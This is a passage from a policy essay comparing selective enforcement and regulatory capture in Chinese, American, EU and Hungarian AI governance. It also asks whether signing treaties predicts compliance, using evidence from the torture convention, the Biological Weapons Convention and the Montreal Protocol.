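The sorting is rough because many cases serve several interests at once. The fine on Didi protected passengers and also punished a company that had listed abroad at a bad moment. The ban on distorting classics could go under culture, politics or good taste.

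Enforcement is slowest in consumer protection. China has required labels on deepfakes since January 2023, but no large AI enforcement campaign targeted missing labels until 2025. The market regulator moves faster when an offender exploits the name of a successful Chinese company, and such cases help the company as much as consumers. In 2026 it published cases against businesses that had used DeepSeek's name without permission or advertised a "Chinese version" of ChatGPT, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, an overview for lawyers.

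Private lawsuits protect people in China more steadily than enforcement campaigns do, because an injured person can sue without waiting for a campaign. Legal 500 describes several cases. The Beijing Internet Court ruled against the unauthorised use of a real person's name and likeness in a companion app. Another court held a platform responsible for defamation after its AI search tool invented false information about someone. A labour tribunal rejected an employer's argument that replacing staff with AI counted as an outside change that justified dismissing them. These rulings do not seem to be timed to political events, and they are the best evidence that not all Chinese AI enforcement is selective.

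The last row of the table is the most important for the theory of authoritarian legalism. Neither CAC statement on the 2026 campaign names a police force, ministry or city government among the offenders. Part of the reason is that the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public. But city governments and state media also run public chatbots and publish AI-generated images, and officials can forget to label them just as others do. A regulator that treated all offenders alike would probably have found at least one government offender.

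### Anthropic and export controls

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which AI developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a law and national security website, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

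The government may have had good grounds. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model that spring because of its ability to hack. But nobody outside the government can check whether officials treated similar models alike. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. One company received an order and another a request, and the public has no criteria for comparing the two cases. The Chinese filing system is more transparent in this narrow respect, because Chinese developers can read most of the pass marks in the 2025 standard.

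Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked that measure as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism, although an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. This history makes it reasonable to ask whether the June order was also selective, but it doesn't prove that it was.

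### The order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A contractor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

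The American order uses vocabulary similar to that of the Chinese rules. Both governments want chatbots to be accurate and unbiased, and both decide what counts as bias. Even on paper, the American order applies its principle unevenly, because its examples of ideology, such as critical race theory and "diversity, equity, and inclusion", all come from one side of American politics.

China's rule on socialist values covers every chatbot offered to the public, while the American order covers only what the federal government buys and says Washington should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Americans can still use chatbots with strong opinions on either side. In December 2025 the White House budget office narrowed the order further in practice. Its guidance mainly asks vendors for documents they often already publish, such as model descriptions and acceptable use rules, and for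 a way to report biased answers.

An order like this may still influence products it does not legally cover. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their models' political even-handedness in the autumn of 2025. They had commercial reasons to do so, and neither test shows that the order prompted its publication. But Angela Huyue Zhang's argument about law as a signal would apply about as well to an American company with large government contracts as to a Chinese company.

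### Facial recognition in Hungary

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament took a single day to pass a law banning public events that breach the country's "child protection" rules, which restrict the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride, an annual march. The law let police use facial recognition to identify participants and set fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). A constitutional amendment in April placed the protection of children above almost every other right, including the right of assembly.

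This seems to conflict with the EU's AI Act, which applies to Hungary. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack, or finding suspects in serious crimes. Attending a banned march is a petty offence and falls under none of these exceptions. The Hungarian government's one plausible defence was that if police photographed the crowd and compared the pictures with a database afterwards, the search might not count as "real-time". The Act's rules on delayed searches were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest. Civil liberties groups replied that a search within minutes would discourage people from marching just as much as a real-time one.

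Enforcement of the Act depends mainly on national authorities, so the state that wanted the cameras was also responsible for policing their use. The European Commission can sue a government, but the process is slow. The Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice in 2022 over the child protection rules. An adviser to the court concluded in June 2025 that the rules broke EU law, but the judges had not ruled by the day of the march. Hungary had accepted the same AI Act as the Netherlands and Ireland, but the Act gave its citizens much less protection that summer.

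### What courts, press and elections changed

The law failed anyway, mostly because of the public. Budapest's mayor declared the march a city event that needed no police permission, and the organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people attended on 28 June 2025. The police later announced that they would not penalise participants, but in January 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor over the march. In April 2026 voters removed Viktor Orbán's government and gave the opposition the two-thirds majority needed to reverse the constitutional amendment as well as the law.

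| Case | Courts | Press and public | Elections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Didi fines | Neither company sued | State media backed the fines | None | Leadership eased off as the economy weakened |
| Chinese companion shutdowns | No known case | Complaints on social media | None | No change to the rules |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | No known ruling | Reporters and lawyers exposed the lack of criteria | Opposition won Congress in November 2026 | Models back in 19 days; framework still secret |
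| US neutrality order | No known ruling | Open criticism | Next president can revoke it | Budget office narrowed it |
| Hungarian facial recognition | No EU ruling before the march | Mass defiance | Government lost power | No fines for marchers |

In these cases, American courts did less than a believer in the rule of law might hope. The new Congress may do more. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), and a subpoena can force officials to hand over documents they have refused to give reporters. Any hearings or subpoenas would still come more than half a year after the order to Anthropic.

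China also corrects itself. The leadership ended its crackdown on technology companies within about two years, and the CAC softened both the Interim Measures and the rules on AI companions after hearing from industry. But these corrections followed the leadership's own interests or the advice of people it chose to consult. Chinese users who lost their AI companions complained online, uninstalled the apps and urged one another to call the authorities and the companies. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, told the Associated Press that she never got to say goodbye. She had no realistic way to make the agencies that wrote the rules respond, and she could not vote to replace them.

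The evidence therefore shows more clearly that China differs from the United States and Hungary in whether selective enforcement gets corrected than in how often it happens. Selective enforcement is routine in China, but comparing its frequency across countries would require knowing the share of similar offences that each government treats differently, which nobody has measured. The few American and Hungarian cases attracted attention because they were unusual or alarming. They do show that people outside the government could block, expose or outlast a selective act, though sometimes late or only in part. In the Chinese cases, outsiders without access to the leadership changed nothing.

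Anyone who relies on a rule in a democracy risks losing it after an election, which can remove a useful rule as easily as an abusive one. The United States lost its reporting threshold for large models this way in January 2025. Voters can't remove a Chinese safety rule, but its enforcement depends on a leadership that cracked down on the technology industry in 2020 and eased off about two years later.

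## Who shapes the rules, and for whose benefit?

AI regulators in China and the West rely on companies for technical knowledge, and the companies often help write the rules that bind them. This can improve the rules, but it can also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation favours the companies' interests over the public's. Capture may leave a safety rule's wording unchanged but stop the rule from protecting anyone.

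### The theory of capture

The American economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Scholars now trace the idea of "regulatory capture" to him, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in that paper.

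On this account, an industry wants four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitutes for its products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because an industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well.

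Stigler also showed how a rule can look like a safety measure and still protect a business. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. In his data across the states, weight limits were stricter where trucks threatened the railways more, but also where the roads were worse, so the public interest seems to have had some influence.

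Industries can win these contests because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. ProMarket (2021) lists the usual means as lobbying, campaign money and jobs for officials after they leave politics. Later writers added information as another source of influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it.

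Regulatory capture is easy to allege because almost any rule pleases some company. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask accusers to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good.

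### What American insiders saw

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024. Most of the experts were American, and the study excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
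|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame the debate, for instance as a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts, such as what data they trained on |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives |
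| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence what the press reports |

The experts also raised career ties but disagreed about how much they mattered. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more that companies would get weak rules, or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said AI developers had no reason to try because their products were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true.

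Seventeen opinions from early 2024 can show which channels companies use, but not whether those channels change policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It identifies 27 known patterns of corporate influence in news coverage of large global AI events, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but Carpenter and Moss would also want to know which policy changed as a result.

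### The EU AI Act

European lobbying comes closer to meeting their test. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Companies pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for the strictest duties. The French company Mistral had a particularly well-placed advocate in its co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister and critic of the technology industry.

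Whether they succeeded depends on which earlier version the final Act is compared with. It was stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models, but milder than the version the European Parliament adopted in 2023. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk.

The later delays are a clearer case. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, with even later dates for AI built into regulated products. The companies clearly wanted a delay, but it is harder to establish whether their request led to the proposal, because the technical standards they needed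 in order to comply really were late. One interviewee in 2024 had suggested that some companies might be slowing the standards bodies on purpose, but nobody else in the study said so.

The proposal did not postpone the duties on the most advanced models, so for catastrophic risk the delay mattered less than the headlines suggested.

### Money in American politics

Technology companies and investors spent heavily before the November 2026 elections. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Leading the Future, a campaign fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Meta set up two funds of its own.

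The money bought little. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer judged in its post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, although AI seems to have decided few votes. Industry money went to both sides, since Anthropic had announced in February a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a pro-safety group.

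The fate of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, is a stronger American example of possible regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Policy moved towards the industry's position, and part of the industry had clearly worked for this. The governor said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. That is a reasonable objection, and nobody has shown that lobbying persuaded him instead.

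AI companies have close personal ties to officials in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Of his colleagues, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI, a defence contractor. Outside industry, Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophic risk, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies during the Biden presidency. Transformer also reports this, and discloses that the foundation, now renamed, is its main funder.

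### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for regulating all frontier AI companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists its main parts as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

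This is Stigler's control over entry, applied to AI. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic's business depends on AI remaining an oligopoly. A rule can limit entry even if it works and its supporters are sincere. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples, American drug approval, whose costs large companies bear far more easily than small ones, and the 2010 bank safety rules, after which many small banks closed.

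Sacks's second argument, made in September, was that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The usual reply is that a company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that don't, while a law would hold everyone back together. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the pause, according to the investor Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The gap between 14 days and 60 could mean that 14 days is the most one company can manage on its own, or that a company is asking others for more restraint than it has shown itself.

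The plan's details somewhat weaken the charge. The pause would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, giving the companies behind it time to catch up. Small companies would probably be exempt if Congress copied the cut-offs in SB 53. The audits and evaluators are more worrying, because they would cost a rich newcomer approaching the frontier about as much as they would cost Anthropic, which has far more revenue.

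*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It puts more emphasis on the risk that other groups, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, might use a regulator to protect their jobs from AI. Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of capture because it serves their own interests. Sacks's investments are a reason to check his claim as carefully as Amodei's.

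Congress has not passed the plan, so no policy has changed and the charge cannot yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, which doesn't suggest that the company controls Washington. The risk would come when the law is drafted. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they pay nothing extra and competitors have to match them. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) sensibly concludes from such worries that AI should be regulated, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules.

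### The Chinese state as investor, regulator and customer

Capture theory assumes that the regulator and the industry are separate. In China the state regulates AI companies, but it also owns shares in them and buys their products. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, studied all three roles, mainly through the 15 companies that the science ministry had named as AI "national champions".

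The state owns surprisingly little of the 15 companies. Its average share is 6.17 percent, and the ownership table shows no state share in ten of them. Nearly half of the combined total comes from its 41.6 percent share in the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. But a "golden share", often just 1 percent, can come with a seat on the board and a veto over major decisions. A fund controlled by the CAC holds small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, so the main regulator of Chinese chatbots is also a shareholder in companies it regulates.

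The Chinese state often pays the companies it regulates to follow its plans. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year to support AI research and model training. Local officials earn promotion partly through growth and new technology, so they also compete for companies by relaxing the rules. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on who was liable in an accident. By 2024 the city had more than 400 of these taxis on its roads, and one hit a pedestrian that year.

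The Chinese state can set strict terms for the companies it buys from. Economists had argued that companies with police contracts gain surveillance data that they can use to improve their commercial products. But Cheng and Lim found that one contract, for a railway police face recognition system, required the company Yitu to hand over its source code and delete all police data. They cite only a few contracts, and they accept that informal data-sharing may happen anyway.

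### Who drafted the 2025 standard?

The 2025 standard, which contains the tests a Chinese chatbot must pass, names its authors. The State Administration for Market Regulation's text lists 41 drafting organisations:

- 23 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax
- 8 universities, including Peking and Tsinghua
- 10 research institutes and state bodies, including the national computer emergency response centre and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police

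The roles overlap even within this list. The drafters include the state-owned operator China Mobile and iFlytek, a voice-recognition company in which China Mobile is a large shareholder.

The text does not suggest that the company majority captured the rules. Compared with the May 2024 draft, the final version has much more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data, which is expensive for developers. The main pass marks also stayed much the same. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes an October 2023 draft with similar limits on objectionable training data and answers to those in the final version. Companies gained some discretion, for example over when to suspend a user. They may also have influenced the first draft, which comparing drafts would not reveal.

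The ministry responsible for public order had a role, through the police institute, in drafting China's main rulebook for the safety of AI products, which also contains the political tests. This does not prove that the institute wrote those tests.

### Collaborative or autocratic?

Companies influence Chinese rules. The CAC has limited technical expertise, and Sheehan reports that it may consult over a hundred outside experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unfair name for AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in state media, but less than two years later it was in the title of the CAC's draft rules. The new name covered far more than face-swapping videos, so Tencent may have helped bring its other products under the rules.

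Ordinary people had some influence too. In September 2020 a magazine exposé showed how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. The public outcry led the CAC to add protections for such workers to its rules on recommendation algorithms. Meanwhile, the police were detaining leaders of the riders' strikes.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the state's approach is "subtle and collaborative" and not necessarily autocratic. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Their examples of bargaining concern subsidies, taxis, drones and technical standards, where Beijing and the companies want the same things. None shows a company winning an argument about political content. They also write that companies follow official priorities without formal instructions because they have absorbed what the state expects, which could equally describe effective autocratic control.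 Since they relied mostly on public documents, which seldom record pressure, they do not claim to have covered every channel of state influence.

Their finding shows that Chinese AI companies are more than instruments of the Party. It also makes the test for capture harder to apply, because a Chinese regulator that favours Baidu may be serving the state's industrial policy as much as Baidu's profits. The Party makes the final decision on what the public interest is, so outsiders have no official standard to hold it to.

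### What capture would do to a safety agreement

Suppose both governments agreed that developers must test each advanced model for help with biological weapons and hold back any that failed.

In the United States, the most likely threat would be companies seeking profit. Some would press for a low pass mark, the right to assess themselves and a later start date, as they did with the EU's AI Act. The leading companies might instead accept strict tests and lobby for paperwork requirements that only they could afford to meet. Much of this would be visible, because lobbyists must register and campaign funds must report their donors.

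In China companies would ask for the same favours, but the decision would rest with a state that profits from their growth. A city might excuse its local champion from a test, much as Wuhan went ahead without waiting for a liability law. The ruling party could also weaken the agreement for the sake of political control. Since *anquan* means both safety and political security, officials could have inspectors spend their time looking for subversive writing and still report accurately that they had tested every model for *anquan*. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. But if the leadership wanted the tests, no company could lobby its way out of them for long.

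Each kind of pressure can strengthen the other. American companies cite the race with China as a reason to avoid regulation, and that argument reaches Chinese officials. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

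## Does signing the same text predict the same conduct?

Companies and ruling parties can weaken a safety agreement after a government signs it, but some governments sign agreements they never intend to keep. Human rights treaties offer the most evidence on how often governments do this, because democracies and dictatorships have ratified the same texts, and the US State Department and Amnesty International have reported for decades on how governments treat their people.

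Researchers have paid most attention to the Convention against Torture, which the UN adopted in 1984 and which took effect in 1987. It obliges governments to outlaw torture and to report on their efforts to a committee of ten experts. States can also accept either or both of two optional articles, which let the committee hear complaints about them from other states (Article 21) and from individuals (Article 22).

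### What ratification predicted

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, used data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years to study treaties on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women in politics. She and a researcher scored torture in each country from 1 (little or none) to 5 (widespread), using the State Department's annual reports for 1985 to 1998.

Countries that had ratified the torture convention scored 2.70 on average, almost the same as the 2.76 average for those that had not. The gap was much wider for Article 21, with averages of 2.06 for countries that had accepted it and 2.85 for those that had not. Hathaway gives exact acceptance rates for countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, and reports a similar pattern among all countries.

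| Level of torture | Ratified the convention | Accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (widespread) | 51% | 2% |

Governments whose police routinely tortured people ratified the convention against torture about as often as governments whose police hardly ever did. Almost none of the governments that routinely tortured people agreed to let outsiders file complaints.

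Hathaway then tested whether countries that had ratified a treaty behaved better than expected, given their wealth, wars, population, political system and past record. Ratification was not reliably associated with better conduct for any treaty, and for several it was associated with worse conduct. She found some evidence that ratifiers behaved better among full democracies. She does not conclude that treaties cause abuse, because abusive governments may be more eager to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. She argues that when nobody checks conduct, governments get credit for the position they take by ratifying, which can relieve the pressure on them to change.

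Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result for 153 countries and six treaties over the years 1976 to 1999. Guatemala, one of their examples, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995. Countries that had ratified more treaties treated their people slightly worse, but this finding lost statistical significance once Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, so the safer conclusion is that ratification did not help.

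They did find better treatment in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. They argue that a treaty nobody enforces still gives activists a promise they can hold the government to, and they call this the "paradox of empty promises". Causation could also run partly the other way, since governments that repress less let their citizens join more organisations.

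China ratified the torture convention in 1988. In a later essay, Hathaway lists China, Algeria, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among ratifiers with documented records of horrific abuse. China also rejected the committee's power to open its own inquiries, and it has not accepted Article 21 or Article 22.

### Why dictatorships sign

The political scientist Beth Simmons and others doubt that dictators sign to please foreign donors, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010). They argue that Western governments would have little reason to reward insincere promises, and that nobody has found evidence that they do. Other researchers therefore looked for reasons inside the dictatorships.

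Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) studied 122 dictatorships between 1984 and 1996. Of these, 46 signed the Convention against Torture, 38 ratified it and only five accepted both Article 21 and Article 22. By one of his two measures of torture, no dictatorship free of torture ratified, while those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 percent a year and those with frequent torture at 5.8 percent.

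He argues that dictatorships with several legal parties are more likely both to torture and to sign. Where one party rules by fear, few people dare to resist, so the police torture less. Where other parties are legal, people test the limits, and some are tortured for going further than the regime will tolerate. The same parties press the ruler for concessions, and signing the convention is an easy one to make. In Cameroon under Paul Biya, the average torture score rose from 2.2 to 4.4 after he legalised other parties. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet legalised parties and signed the convention in the same year, 1987. Signing had consequences he had not expected, because a decade later British and Spanish courts used the convention against him.

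Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, doubt that opposition parties would press for a treaty that doesn't restrain the ruler. They argue that dictators sign because they don't intend to comply. The convention exposes a ruler to arrest and extradition, as Pinochet found, but mainly after he loses power. So a ruler who signs and keeps torturing signals to his opponents that he doesn't plan to lose power, and if they believe him, they give up sooner.

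Hollyer and Rosendorff tested their theory on 129 authoritarian regimes from 1985 to 1996. At any given time, regimes that had signed were roughly half as likely to fall as similar regimes that had not. They do not claim that signing caused the difference. Rulers determined to stay in power may be more willing to sign, which the theory also predicts.

Neither theory fits China very well. China has no legal opposition parties that could extract concessions, and if ratification in October 1988 was meant to discourage protest, it failed, since huge crowds filled Tiananmen Square the following spring. Under both theories, though, a repressive government may sign a text for reasons that have nothing to do with obeying it, and this is the point that matters for AI.

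### Simmons's reply

Simmons is the most optimistic researcher in this debate. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she found that human rights practice improved on average after treaty ratification, with the gains concentrated in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She thinks most governments ratify sincerely and calls the others "false positives".

In Simmons's account, foreign governments almost never enforce human rights treaties. The treaties work domestically, by putting an issue on the government's agenda, giving lawyers something to cite and encouraging people to organise. People organise when they want a right badly and have some chance of winning it. Citizens of a stable democracy have little reason to mobilise because they already have most of the rights. In a stable autocracy, people have strong reasons to mobilise but little hope of success.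 *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) gives Tiananmen Square as an example.

She also ran a survey experiment among well-informed people in the United States and Colombia. She asked them all whether their government should follow rules against the psychological abuse of detainees, even if that meant gathering less intelligence. A random half also read that the torture convention, which their government had ratified, outlaws such abuse. That half was more likely to want their government to honour the commitment. Such opinions don't necessarily change government policy, though, and the Chinese state censors much of the debate that could turn them into pressure on the government.

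Simmons and the sceptics disagree less about China than their titles suggest. She expects signing to have the least effect in stable autocracies, and the sceptics find no effect there. They disagree mostly about countries between stable autocracy and stable democracy.

There is good reason not to apply this evidence directly to catastrophic AI risk. In explaining why human rights law is harder to enforce than trade law, Hathaway points out that other states lose nothing when a government tortures its own citizens, so they have little reason to retaliate. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, so other governments would have a much stronger reason to care whether China or the United States kept its word. Arms control and environmental treaties are closer comparisons.

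### A weapons programme under a weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its depositaries, the states that keep the official copies. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker but developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

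The convention has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible. The proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

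The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its word. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe it had ended. Without inspections the United States could not prove that it had stopped, and Soviet officials could tell themselves that they were only keeping up.

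The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two powers signed in the same year, is a useful contrast because the Soviet government was just as secretive about missiles. That treaty limited defences against long-range missiles and relied on satellites to check compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down. Detection led to a correction, though a slow one, while the biological programme continued through the same years.

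### A breach that showed up in the air

CFC-11, a gas that factories once used widely to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, banned its production worldwide from 2010. China received international money to phase out CFCs and reported that it had done so.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the American government's atmospheric research agency, reported in the journal *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012, which meant factories somewhere had to be making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using it because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

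In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used air monitors in South Korea and Japan to trace the source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because few monitors were close enough to other possible sources.

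Chinese officials inspected factories and closed illegal producers, though they reported finding far less CFC-11 than the monitors implied. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, their level before the rise. China, a one-party state with a poor record on the torture convention, had corrected a breach of another treaty within about two years of its exposure.

The Soviet and Chinese cases differed in who broke the rules as well as in monitoring. The Soviet leadership itself ordered the breach. In China the offenders were mostly small private factories that were also breaking Chinese law, and Beijing lost little by closing them. Air monitoring would have been much less effective against a programme that the leadership wanted to keep. A rule on AI would face both problems, since private developers and armies might both ignore it.

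### Sharing locks with an enemy

Rivals sometimes cooperate on safety without a treaty. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when the United States has helped other nuclear powers protect their weapons against accidents and theft. In the early 1960s, American engineers were fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating the weapons. The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to have similar locks, because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer would have killed Americans. Officials discussed the American locks openly to encourage this, including in a 1962 speech.

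Ding argues that some safety technologies are harder to share than others. Soviet engineers could build a lock once they knew the basic idea, so the United States could help them without revealing how its own weapons worked. More complex safety systems depend on know-how that people pass on by working together, which requires trust between the laboratories. American and Russian scientists built that trust in the 1990s and worked together to secure nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a similar exchange, but it ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

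These are only a few cases, and the United States was the helper in all of them. They show that cooperation can go badly wrong when the shared knowledge has other uses, or when one side suspects that it does. But the lock case is a rare example in which neither side had to believe a promise. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, and the United States lost nothing if the Soviet Union ignored the advice.

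### Do autocracies cooperate less?

Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff, in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002), found that democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements. They argue that voters cannot easily tell whether the government is to blame for a bad economy. A trade agreement reassures voters because other countries will complain if the government gives in to special interests.

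Brett Ashley Leeds found in a 1999 article in the *American Journal of Political Science* that two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperate more than a democracy and an autocracy do, which is discouraging for Washington and Beijing. But Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014) that single-party regimes cooperate more than those run by a strongman or the army, because their leaders answer to a party and find it harder to change policy on a whim. China is a single-party regime, but Xi Jinping has removed his own term limit and concentrated power in himself, so this advantage may be shrinking.

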